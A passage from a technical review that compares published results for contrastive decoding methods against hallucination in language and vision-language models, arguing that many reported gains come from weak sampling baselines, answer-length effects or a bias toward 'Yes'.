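For news summaries, Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 and measured faithfulness with FactKB, a classifier that judges whether a summary agrees with its article. The score rose for all eight models on both datasets. For LLaMA-30B, it rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN-DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum, which has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One of the articles reports the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally. With ordinary decoding, the summary called him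 "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, which the article excerpt doesn't mention. With the subtraction, the summary named two of his television series and left out the age.

These comparisons used sampling, unlike the question-answering tests, so sharpening could account for some of the gain. Wang and colleagues later found that switching Llama3-70B from sampling to greedy decoding on CNN-DM raised its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, from 17.5 to 23.5. LLaMA-30B also gained six points from the subtraction in the 2023 test. The models differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the result makes greedy decoding the fairer baseline.

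Wang and colleagues ran that comparison, scoring summaries with AlignScore, another automatic measure of agreement with the source. Each cell lists the scores for greedy decoding, the subtraction at α = 0.5, and AdaCAD, in that order. AdaCAD sets α at each token by how much the two views differ. In TofuEval, the model summarizes interviews and meetings, focusing on a given topic.

| Model | CNN-DM | XSum | TofuEval |
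|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.3 / 89.0 / 91.2 | 85.2 / 82.4 / 84.3 | 66.1 / 80.4 / 80.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.3 / 91.4 / 94.4 | 83.7 / 86.9 / 86.8 | 68.2 / 83.4 / 80.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 91.4 / 91.0 / 95.0 | 85.3 / 84.3 / 85.8 | 76.7 / 83.9 / 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8 / 90.6 / 93.1 | 58.8 / 84.9 / 86.8 | 63.1 / 67.6 / 74.0 |
| Llama3-70B, instruction-tuned | 88.2 / 88.5 / 88.7 | 82.4 / 86.5 / 85.3 | 78.6 / 79.9 / 81.2 |

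On the news datasets, most of the fixed-weight gain disappears for the Llama base models (those without instruction tuning), though Mistral-7B still benefits a lot. The improvement is more consistent on TofuEval. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the older news articles were in the models' training data, which would leave little conflict between the articles and the models' own knowledge.

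Copied sentences agree perfectly with the source, however, so a method that copies more will probably get a higher automatic score on average, even if some of its summaries are badly wrong. In one TofuEval example about a city's 2016 budget, the fixed-weight method copied a sentence from the meeting transcript and then continued the transcript with an invented speech by a city manager.

In a replication with eight models, Xu used sampling and a smaller weight, α = 0.3. FactKB scores rose for six models on CNN-DM and for all eight on XSum. Xu also tested query-focused summaries, which must answer a particular question about the document. Faithfulness improved for seven models on Debatepedia, a set of debate questions, and for five, with one tie, on the medical set PubMedQA.

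These gains came with lower agreement with the reference summaries. Averaged over the eight models, raising α from 0 to 0.5 on Debatepedia increased FactKB from 32.7 to 38.7 and lowered ROUGE-L from 13.8 to 13.0. PubMedQA showed the same trade-off. The largest drop was for the larger FLAN-T5 on Debatepedia, where ROUGE-L fell from 18.6 to 14.5 at α = 0.3. Xu's explanation is that the human summaries in these datasets rephrase heavily, so output that stays closer to the document's wording matches them less.

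Khandelwal and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on five datasets with answers of a paragraph or more. The fixed-weight subtraction raised average faithfulness by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.1 points but lowered overlap with the reference answers. Their own method, CoCoA, raised faithfulness by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

Training is another way to make long answers more faithful. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of short factual claims and asked them to write a text that included every claim and added no others. Some lists contain deliberately false claims, such as that Oscar Wilde discovered quantum mechanics. Even the best models they tested, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, omitted or added a claim in more than 70% of texts. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this task raised its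 average F1 score from 69.1% to 91.0%.

### When the document and the model agree

In every NQ-Swap example, the document conflicts with the model's knowledge. To test cases without a conflict, Wang and colleagues made NQ-Synth. They asked Llama3-70B 500 questions without a document and wrote its answers into the passages, whether right or wrong. If the model answered that the *Chicago Fire* season had 22 episodes, they put 22 in the passage. Khandelwal and colleagues later ran CoCoA on the same data. COIECD, from Yuan and colleagues, applies the subtraction only to tokens that it classifies as conflicting.

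| Method | NQ-Swap | NQ-Synth |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| Fixed α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |
| CoCoA | 80.8 | 86.6 |

The fixed weight gains 28 points when the document conflicts with the model's knowledge and loses 24 when it doesn't. If these results held elsewhere, the fixed weight would help overall only where at least 46% of questions involved a conflict and the user always wanted the document followed. The threshold would be about 14% for AdaCAD and about 5% for CoCoA.

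The fixed weight does worse still on ordinary question sets. Wang and colleagues tested four base models on NQ-Swap and five other datasets, and Khandelwal and colleagues added CoCoA. These are averages over the four models:

| Method | NQ-Swap | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 53.8 | 60.6 |
| Fixed α = 1 | 76.6 | 42.0 |
| COIECD | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| AdaCAD | 66.9 | 60.7 |
| CoCoA | 82.2 | 67.2 |

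Wang and colleagues report that AdaCAD beats greedy decoding by an average of 2.4 points across the six datasets. Nearly all of that gain comes from NQ-Swap. On the other five datasets the difference is about 0.2 points, so AdaCAD's main benefit there is avoiding the harm that a fixed weight does.

CoCoA's results look far better but call for caution. Khandelwal and colleagues' scores for the older methods on these datasets match Wang and colleagues' to the second decimal, so the two sets of baseline scores are not independent. When Jiang and colleagues tested CoCoA, it scored lower on average than greedy decoding with all four of their base models. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Mistral-7B with CoCoA scored 87.7% in the original paper and 23.9% in Jiang and colleagues' tests. CoCoA's published formula also differs from its public code, as described earlier.

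Yuan and colleagues looked for conflicts in unaltered datasets. They asked each model the questions without a document and called a question conflicting if the model got it wrong. This definition includes questions the model simply didn't know the answer to, so many of the conflicts involve no strong prior. On NQ, the fixed weight raised LLaMA2-13B's score from 38.5% to 40.5% on the conflicting questions and lowered it from 73.1% to 67.5% on the others. COIECD scored 39.9% and 72.4% respectively.

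StrategyQA is more informative because its answers are just "true" or "false", which leaves little room for changes in length. On questions LLaMA2-13B had answered incorrectly without the document, the fixed weight increased accuracy from 57.4% to 77.3%, probably because the document had already moved the right answer nearly into first place. On questions it had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.3%, probably because the document had slightly weakened a right answer that was already in first place. Overall accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.5%, and COIECD reached 85.8%.

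The benefit can disappear when a search system chooses the document. Yuan and colleagues took NQ questions that the model could not answer alone and supplied the top passage from a standard retriever. Greedy decoding answered 16.8% exactly, fixed-weight contrastive decoding 16.2% and COIECD 16.8%. With an ideal filter that removed unhelpful passages, the scores were 34.9%, 34.1% and 35.8%, so the quality of the passage mattered far more than the decoding method.

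### TriState-Bench

All of these tests treated the document as correct. Jiang and colleagues designed TriState-Bench to include incorrect documents and to first measure each model's own knowledge.

The test uses 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The facts cover different occupations, periods, continents and fields so that the test isn't full of famous names, which most models can already answer questions about. Each fact comes with three wordings of one question, a correct passage based on web search results, and a false passage that substitutes a similar name.

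To measure a model's prior knowledge of a fact, Jiang and colleagues have it answer all three wordings of the question without a passage, once with greedy decoding and several times with sampling. A wording counts as known if the greedy answer and most of the samples contain an accepted name. It counts as unknown if the greedy answer is wrong and the samples are rarely right. They keep the fact only if all three wordings fall in the same category, which removes lucky guesses and facts the model knows only unreliably. Depending on the model, between 11% and 20% of the facts were clearly unknown.

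They then test 400 questions in each of three states:

- **Correction:** the prior is wrong and the passage is right. For example, a model that doesn't know who discovered what stars are made of gets a passage about Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin.
- **Resistance:** the prior is right and the passage is wrong, such as a passage that makes John Adams the first US president.
- **Agreement:** the prior and the passage are both right, as with a passage about George Washington.

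They leave out cases where both are wrong, since no mixture of the two views could be expected to find the truth.

Each cell below gives the exact-match percentage for correction, resistance and agreement. ARR, their own method, moves the output towards the more confident view.

| Method | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 2.0 / 91.5 / 91.0 | 0.0 / 71.8 / 71.8 | 0.0 / 74.3 / 74.3 | 0.0 / 94.3 / 94.3 |
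| Greedy with passage | 59.5 / 4.5 / 64.8 | 91.3 / 5.3 / 82.8 | 89.5 / 1.0 / 86.0 | 86.5 / 1.8 / 93.8 |
| Fixed α = 1 | 21.8 / 0.8 / 21.3 | 70.5 / 0.3 / 25.0 | 25.8 / 0.3 / 36.3 | 66.0 / 0.5 / 72.5 |
| COIECD | 30.3 / 1.8 / 35.0 | 85.0 / 1.0 / 72.8 | 65.8 / 0.5 / 56.8 | 80.0 / 1.0 / 84.0 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 / 3.3 / 48.5 | 91.0 / 2.3 / 83.3 | 81.3 / 0.8 / 82.3 | 85.3 / 1.8 / 93.3 |
| CoCoA | 31.3 / 1.0 / 30.0 | 55.5 / 0.5 / 32.0 | 26.5 / 0.3 / 30.8 | 80.3 / 1.5 / 85.5 |
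| ARR | 75.0 / 33.3 / 76.8 | 88.0 / 22.5 / 82.0 | 85.8 / 15.8 / 88.3 | 84.3 / 17.0 / 93.8 |

Even without any subtraction, a false passage cuts Llama2-13B's accuracy under greedy decoding from 94% to under 2% on the same questions. The four older methods stay below 3.5%. ARR recovers between 16% and 33%, but still leaves the model wrong on most questions it could have answered alone.

It is less clear that a user would want resistance here. When a passage is supplied, the prompt begins "Using only the references listed below, answer the following question," so a model that replies "John Adams" is following instructions. That answer would score a point on NQ-Swap but scores none on the resistance test. The two tests alter passages in much the same way but use opposite answer keys, so a method that improves on one will tend to get worse on the other. Which result matters depends on the application,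 since someone asking about a contract wants its terms, while someone asking a search assistant about history wants the truth.

ARR can also lower scores on ordinary questions. On NQ, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.4% to 48.4%, and Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B also scored lower. Across the study's four standard datasets, ARR raised the average score by about two points for Llama3-8B and lowered it by about one point for each of the other three models. With the instruction-tuned Llama2-13B, resistance improved from 0.5% to 11.0%, but correction fell from 77.0% to 59.2% and agreement from 73.0% to 62.3%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

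The direction of ARR's adjustment seems to matter more for its TriState-Bench score than the size. When Jiang and colleagues kept the rule for choosing the direction but fixed the size, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.9% over the three states, compared with 63.3% for the full method, 54.8% for AdaCAD and 58.8% for greedy decoding.

### Run-on answers, cut-off answers and filler

The fixed weight also does badly when the document agrees with the model's own knowledge. In this agreement state, setting α = 1 reduced Llama3-8B's score from 65% to 21% and Mistral-7B's from 83% to 25%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drops to different failures in different models.

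Llama3-8B tends to give long-winded answers, as in the earlier example about Sudan's pyramids. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem with the larger Llama3-70B. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, it wrote two sentences about people who had climbed them and never gave the number.

Qwen2.5-7B stops too soon, for example shortening "Sargasso Sea" to "Sargasso". Exact matching marks all of these answers wrong, though a reader might accept some.

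Mistral-7B collapses into filler, such as a copyright notice from a tutoring website or the bare word "Instructions:". These answers contain no usable information.

The study's second measure, F1, helps tell these failures apart because it gives partial credit for shared words. "Sargasso" scores 67% against "Sargasso Sea", a 20-word sentence that includes "Sudan" scores about 10%, and filler scores zero. In the agreement state at α = 1, Qwen2.5-7B had an exact-match score of 36.3% and an F1 of 56.2%, so many of its failed answers contained part of the right one. Llama3-8B had 21.3% and 37.9%. Mistral-7B had 25.0% and 27.5%, which fits answers unrelated to the question.

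Llama3-8B's other scores suggest why its answers start to run on. It matched 91% of the agreement answers exactly without a passage, but only 65% with a correct passage and greedy decoding. A correct passage can't have supplied a wrong answer, so it must have changed the form of the answer, probably by making the model more likely to continue in the passage's style. The subtraction amplifies whatever the passage changes, including style.

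Results at τ = 0.75, which gives the prior slightly more influence than ordinary decoding does, support this reading. Llama3-8B improved in all three states, from 59.5% to 70.5% in correction, from 4.5% to 17.8% in resistance and from 64.8% to 81.8% in agreement. The gain in correction is hard to explain any other way, because the prior is wrong in that state. Giving it more weight can't make the model choose the right name more often, but it can make the model stop after the name.

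### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

The subtraction raised LLaMA-30B's score on ordinary NQ from 23.8% to 34.0% in the 2023 paper, but lowered Llama3-8B's from 31.6% to 14.8% in the 2026 paper, which used the same formula and α. Neither paper explains the reversal, so the explanation below is an inference from their set-ups and scores.

Part of the answer is probably that newer models need less help to follow a document. With greedy decoding, LLaMA-30B scored 9.6% on NQ-Swap in Shi and colleagues' test, while the smaller Llama3-8B scored about 48% in Wang and colleagues' test. In TriState-Bench, the false passages overrode nearly every correct prior without any subtraction. Once the document's answer ranks first, increasing its lead doesn't change the output of greedy decoding, but the side effects of subtraction remain. FLAN-T5 showed the same pattern in 2023, with a high starting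 score, small gains on conflicts and a loss on ordinary questions.

Instruction tuning should push in the same direction. In Wang and colleagues' tests on six datasets, α = 1 lowered the average scores of the four base models by 3 to 22 points, while the changes for the instruction-tuned versions ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of nearly 4. But instruction tuning did not reliably protect models in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B's score on TriviaQA fell from 37.0% to 8.9%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it fell only from 64.0% to 52.3%.

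As noted earlier, the two groups' procedures must differ. The base version of Llama3-8B shows the same gap between their results on NQ. Wang and colleagues measured a drop from 44.6% to 36.0%, while Jiang and colleagues later measured a drop from 31.6% to 14.8%, on about 3,200 questions each. One visible difference is that Wang and colleagues put the passage before the instruction in the prompt, and Jiang and colleagues put it after. That could easily change how often a base model stops after a short answer.

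In both studies, the prompt for the degraded view also omits the instruction to use only the references. The subtraction therefore amplifies the effects of both that instruction and the passage, and different wording could change the adjustment.

Exact matching then counts correct answers in a different form as errors. The clearest case is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which answers in full sentences such as "Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin determined that stars are composed primarily of hydrogen and helium". It scored no higher than 3% on TriState-Bench overall with any decoding method, although many of its answers were evidently correct. The problem also appears with Mistral-7B. The calibration selected facts that this model knew, accepting any answer that contained the right name. When the model answered those questions again without a passage, exact matching accepted only 72% of its answers.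 Most of the other 28% were probably correct but in the wrong form.

Scoring can't explain all of the losses. Filler and "Lyon" as the capital of France are wrong under any scoring method, and the losses on StrategyQA occurred with one-word answers. But the drop in scores on ordinary questions, for example from 31.6% to 14.8%, probably overstates how often the subtraction made a model choose the wrong fact. The most direct way to check would be to rerun the 2023 and 2026 tests with one prompt and a score that accepts correct answers of any length, but nobody appears to have done this.

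## Image tasks: the reported gains and simpler explanations for them

The published results for contrastive decoding look more consistent on images than on text. Accuracy on the POPE benchmark rises for nearly every model, and run-on answers don't distort the scores because each answer is just "Yes" or "No". But most of these comparisons use a baseline that samples its answers at random, and much of the gain disappears when the baseline uses greedy decoding instead.

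### The original results

Leng and colleagues tested VCD, which subtracts the logits computed from a noisy copy of the image, on 27,000 POPE questions. The questions used images from MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, with three versions of the test for each collection, in which the choice of absent objects was random, popular or adversarial. Both the baseline and VCD sampled their answers. VCD raised accuracy for all three models on all nine versions, by up to 5.8 points.

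The table gives the results for MSCOCO with randomly chosen absent objects. The last column follows from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Decoding | Accuracy | Present objects affirmed (recall) | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Sampling | 83.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | 87.7% | 83.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-VL | Sampling | 84.7% | 72.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-VL | VCD | 88.6% | 81.9% | 4.6% |
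| InstructBLIP | Sampling | 80.7% | 79.2% | 17.8% |
| InstructBLIP | VCD | 84.5% | 79.3% | 10.3% |

For LLaVA-1.5, recall rose by more than ten points while precision slipped from 92.1% to 91.4%. The model recognised many more of the objects in the pictures but also said "Yes" to slightly more that weren't there. POPE counts affirming an absent object as a hallucination, so VCD made LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL hallucinate more often even though it made them more accurate. On the adversarial version, where priors should cause the most errors, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.9% while the share of absent objects it affirmed rose from 14.8% to 21.5%. Only InstructBLIP shows the pattern the method is supposed to produce.

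Leng and colleagues also used four tasks from MME, on the existence, number, position and colour of objects. The total score rose from 565 to 605 for LLaVA-1.5, from 587 to 597 for Qwen-VL and from 380 to 448 for InstructBLIP. The baseline scores had standard deviations of 31 to 40 points over five runs, so the Qwen-VL gain could be due to chance.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, graded free-form descriptions on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 24 varied pictures. With contrastive decoding, average accuracy out of ten rose from 3.2 to 4.2 for LLaVA-1.5, from 3.8 to 4.2 for InstructBLIP and from 4.8 to 6.7 for Qwen-VL. In one published example, a man irons clothes on the back of a taxi, but the baseline description has him standing on a wine rack. No obvious prior connects taxis with wine racks, so this error looks more like an unlucky sample than a result of the model's priors.

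Researchers made similar claims for the later methods. Wang and colleagues expected ICD, which subtracts the logits produced under a misleading instruction, to remove objects that a model adds because they often appear together. Huo and colleagues compared ICD with VCD and their own method, SID, which keeps only the least-attended image tokens in the second pass. With sampling, LLaVA-1.5's average adversarial accuracy across the three collections was 76.0% without subtraction, 77.3% with VCD, 79.1% with ICD and 82.5% with SID.

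### More "Yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argued that these improvements have nothing to do with hallucination. They first asked LLaVA-1.5 the POPE questions using only the degraded inputs. On the random version of POPE's MSCOCO questions, where half the correct answers are "Yes", the model said "Yes" to 39% of the questions with the full image, 28% with the noisy image and 24% with SID's reduced set of image tokens. VCD and SID rely on the degraded input to make the model report objects that its prior suggests, but it mostly made the model stop reporting objects that were there.

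Subtracting such a view can change a model's answer from "No" to "Yes". Suppose a picture contains no fork, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 40% with the clean image and 20% with the noisy one. The log-odds of "Yes" are −0.4 and −1.4. At α = 1 the adjusted log-odds are 2 × (−0.4) + 1.4 = +0.6, so the model now wrongly answers "Yes". If the picture did contain a fork, the same change would correct a mistake. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how many of the model's hesitant "No" answers are wrong.

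Yin and colleagues tested this with greedy decoding, which removes any effect of sampling. On the random version of MSCOCO, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" too rarely. VCD raised the share of "Yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial version of GQA, the model already answered "Yes" too often. VCD raised that share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

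The appendix to Leng and colleagues' paper contains almost the same result for the first case. With greedy decoding, the subtraction raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.5%. The precision and recall given there imply that it also raised the hallucination rate on this version of the test, measured as the share of absent objects the model said were present, from 2.1% to 7.6%.

MSCOCO is also unusually favourable to VCD. When Yin and colleagues tested the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model with greedy decoding on all nine versions of POPE, VCD improved results on only two, both from MSCOCO, and worsened them on seven. Average accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.3%. Errors in the MSCOCO labels may explain part of the difference. A model is marked correct for hallucinating an object that the labels wrongly list as present, and Neuhaus and Hein found far more mistakes among the official "yes" answers than among the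 "no" answers.

To show how little a gain on MSCOCO proves, Yin and colleagues built two controls that push answers towards "Yes" without any degraded view. One adds a sentence to the prompt asking the model to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of "Yes" answers, for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model with greedy decoding on MSCOCO:

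| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 / 39.2 | 85.8 / 40.4 | 83.6 / 42.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 / 46.4 | 86.2 / 48.8 | 81.9 / 53.1 |
| SID | 87.9 / 42.4 | 85.1 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.9 |
| Prompt asking for "Yes" | 87.6 / 40.2 | 86.2 / 41.6 | 83.7 / 44.0 |
| Forced "Yes" on close calls | 89.6 / 44.2 | 87.3 / 46.5 | 83.6 / 50.1 |

The forced "Yes" matches or beats both contrastive methods in every column. For the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, the extra sentence in the prompt alone beats VCD in all three columns, for example scoring 90.2% against 89.2% on the random version.

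Two methods can fix the same number of answers for different reasons, so a control that matches VCD's score doesn't prove that VCD works the same way. Comparing them is more informative when they produce about the same share of "Yes" answers. On A-OKVQA's random version, the forced "Yes" gave 51.3% "Yes" answers and 89.0% accuracy, while VCD gave 52.0% and 86.8%. On GQA's random version, the shares were again nearly equal, and accuracy was 89.4% for the forced "Yes" and 88.0% for VCD. If the noisy image helped identify which "No" answers were wrong, VCD should have been more accurate in these comparisons.

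Yin and colleagues also question whether priors cause most hallucinations. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counts four uncut fruits in a picture, and VCD doesn't change the answer. The count drops to three, two and zero after 100, 300 and 500 steps of added noise. They think the model failed to connect the word "uncut" with the image, an error that subtracting a prior can't fix. One picture can't establish how common such errors are. The example also shows that the noise used in practice is milder than the published formula suggests, because under that formula a hundred steps at γ = 0.1 would leave almost nothing of the photograph.

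### The cutoff and greedy decoding

The other explanation applies to experiments that use sampling. When Yin and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a picture contained a cell phone, it gave the correct "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers correctly here, while sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. VCD, ICD and SID all include the plausibility cutoff, usually with β = 0.1, which in this case discards every token below 9.12%. The cutoff therefore removes "Yes", and the model always answers "No" without any contribution from the degraded view.

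Yin and colleagues therefore ran ordinary sampling with the cutoff and no subtraction. These are accuracies for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, with plain greedy decoding added for comparison:

| Decoding | MSCOCO random | MSCOCO popular | MSCOCO adversarial | GQA random | GQA popular | GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Sampling with cutoff | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
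| Sampling with VCD | 87.8 | 85.8 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Sampling with SID | 86.6 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 84.9 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Greedy | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 84.0 | 80.9 |

On GQA's popular and adversarial versions, the cutoff alone scores within 0.1 points of VCD. On MSCOCO's random version, VCD scores 2.4 points higher than the cutoff alone, but the shift towards "Yes" also helps there.

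The paper overstates the cutoff's effect in two places. It reports an improvement of about 2.5%, but the gains in this table are 1.2 to 1.8 points. It also says the cutoff reduces sampling to greedy search, but at β = 0.1 a wrong answer with a probability of 10% could still be sampled. The cutoff closes about half the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on MSCOCO and less than a third of it on GQA. For anyone choosing a decoding method, though, the last row strengthens the case against VCD, because greedy decoding needs no second pass and matches or beats sampled VCD in five of the six columns.

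The evidence on ICD is harder to use. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model on MSCOCO and A-OKVQA, ICD and the cutoff alone have identical reported accuracy, F1 and share of "Yes" answers on all six versions of the test. Either the misleading instruction had no effect in this set-up, or the two rows of results come from the same run.

Results in Leng and colleagues' appendix already suggested that randomness was the main issue, because VCD helped less when the baseline was less random. They compared LLaVA-1.5 with and without VCD under several sampling rules on MSCOCO's random version. At a temperature of 1.5, which makes sampling more random, VCD added 7.7 points of accuracy. It added 4.4 points to plain sampling, 2.8 at a temperature of 0.7 and 1.4 to greedy decoding.

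They also varied VCD's two settings on MME's perception tasks. Changing α between 0.25 and 1 moved LLaVA-1.5's score by less than 30 points, within the variation between runs. Changing the cutoff, β, made a much larger difference. The score was 1,299 without a cutoff, 1,341 at β = 0.1 and 1,474 at β = 0.5, the strictest setting they tried. Yin and colleagues later measured 1,475 for greedy decoding with no subtraction. The best VCD setting thus did about as well as greedy decoding because its cutoff discarded nearly every alternative to the top token.

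Huo and colleagues removed the cutoff from VCD, ICD and SID but kept the subtraction. On POPE's random version, LLaVA-1.5 with sampling and no subtraction scored 84.9%. Without the cutoff, VCD scored 83.3% and ICD 82.7%, both below that baseline. SID still scored 87.2%, which suggests that its gain doesn't come mainly from the cutoff, though it could still come from sharpening.

### Losses on MME and in captions

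Yin and colleagues also tested tasks on which a shift towards "Yes" should not help. They attribute the losses on MME to the fact that the model did not initially lean towards "No" on that benchmark. The captions that CHAIR scores contain no yes-or-no answers. Higher MME scores and lower CHAIR scores are better.

| Decoding | MME perception | MME cognition | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
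| Greedy | 1475.1 | 349.6 | 21.6 | 7.2 |
| Greedy with VCD | 1389.9 | 294.6 | 25.4 | 8.1 |
| Greedy with SID | 1396.4 | 304.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 |
| Sampling | 1282.1 | 286.7 | 23.2 | 7.7 |
| Sampling with cutoff | 1392.4 | 302.6 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| Sampling with VCD | 1361.7 | 278.6 | 25.8 | 8.3 |
| Sampling with SID | 1364.6 | 284.1 | 25.2 | 7.9 |

Adding VCD to sampling raises the MME perception score by about 80 points, close to the 85 that Leng and colleagues had reported for the same tasks. But switching from sampling to greedy decoding raises the score by 193 points, and adding VCD to greedy decoding lowers it by 85. Huo and colleagues also found that the greedy MME score fell from 1,511 to 1,489 with VCD and 1,473 with ICD, though it rose slightly, to 1,520, with SID.

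The caption results conflict. In Huo and colleagues' greedy-decoding tests, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 49.6 to 46.8 and SID lowered it to 44.2, while Yin and colleagues found that both methods raised it. Caption length can easily change this score by several points, but neither paper's CHAIR table reports it. Yin and colleagues' captions were probably much shorter, since their baseline score was 21.6, compared with 49.6 in Huo and colleagues' tests.

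Caption length may also explain VCD's largest CHAIR-S improvement in Huo and colleagues' table. VCD lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIR-S from 54.6 to 44.0, but CHAIR-I stayed at 13.6. Fewer captions contained a false object, even though the same share of the objects mentioned was false. The most likely reason is that the captions named fewer objects overall.

### Newer models

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP date from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, added two open models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They asked each model to describe 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail. These are the CHAIR-S scores, with β = 0.1 wherever the cutoff applies:

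| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with cutoff | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The newer models hallucinate much less with any decoding method, and the subtraction helps them little. Greedy decoding has the best score in every column, but that comparison is slightly unfair because the contrastive methods sample. It is fairer to compare VCD and SID with sampling that uses the same cutoff, since only the subtraction differs. VCD does worse than the cutoff alone on all three models, and SID does worse on both newer ones. This may be because the subtraction boosts some of the less likely words that survived the cutoff, which restores some of the randomness the cutoff removed. Differences in length could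 also explain part of this, as with the earlier caption tests.

Bendre and colleagues also measured how closely text generated with the cutoff resembles greedy text, dividing the number of word fragments two answers share by the number that appear in either. For LLaVA-1.5, the overlap with greedy decoding was 0.34 without a cutoff, 0.41 at the usual β = 0.1, and 0.97 at β = 1. The usual cutoff therefore leaves the wording of long answers far from greedy, yet for both newer models it achieves over 90% of greedy decoding's reduction in CHAIR-S. Avoiding very unlikely words appears to matter more for hallucination than always choosing the most likely one.

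Both newer models are small by current standards and answer directly, so these results are weak evidence about large models that reason at length before answering. What a reasoning model writes about the image also becomes part of the input to the second pass, which could shrink the difference between the two passes.

### What defenders can still argue

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still presents contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination, despite the critique by Yin and colleagues. Their claim that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucinations is broader than their experiments, which covered LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL but not InstructBLIP.

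InstructBLIP is the obvious counterexample. VCD cut the share of absent objects it affirmed from 17.8% to 10.3% and left recall unchanged, which a shift towards "Yes" can't explain. But that baseline used sampling. Huo and colleagues' averages over the three collections include greedy decoding:

| InstructBLIP accuracy | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| Sampling with VCD | 84.1 | 76.3 |
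| Greedy | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| Greedy with VCD | 84.5 | 76.0 |

On the random version, greedy decoding alone accounts for the whole gain. On the adversarial version, where a correction for priors ought to help most, VCD still beats greedy decoding by 1.4 points. However, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that InstructBLIP answered "yes" for roughly a third of the absent objects with or without VCD. Most of the 1.4 points came from recognising more of the objects that were present.

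Defenders can also argue that only some degraded views cause the shift towards "Yes". Chen and colleagues, who built the CONCOR benchmark, accept the criticism of VCD and SID but found a different pattern for two other methods. On the 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE, ICD made LLaVA-1.5 answer "Yes" less often for both present and absent objects. AvisC, which keeps only the image tokens that attract the most attention, raised the share of "Yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% for present objects and lowered it from 8.1% to 7.0% for absent ones. A method that really distinguishes present objects from absent ones should move the two shares in opposite directions.

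Chen and colleagues' baseline again used sampling, however. Bendre and colleagues ran the same model on the same questions with greedy decoding and no subtraction, and it answered yes for 76.7% of present objects and 5.7% of absent ones. Both figures are better than AvisC's, so AvisC's improvement may come only from reduced randomness. Running AvisC with greedy decoding would settle this.

The evidence for a real effect is strongest for SID. In Huo and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, SID beat plain greedy decoding for all four models on all three versions of POPE, while VCD did worse than plain greedy decoding in nine of the twelve cases. On the adversarial version, SID raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.1% to 83.2%. When they instead added logits from a pass that kept the most-attended image tokens, rather than subtracting logits from a pass that kept the least-attended ones, accuracy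 reached only 80.1%.

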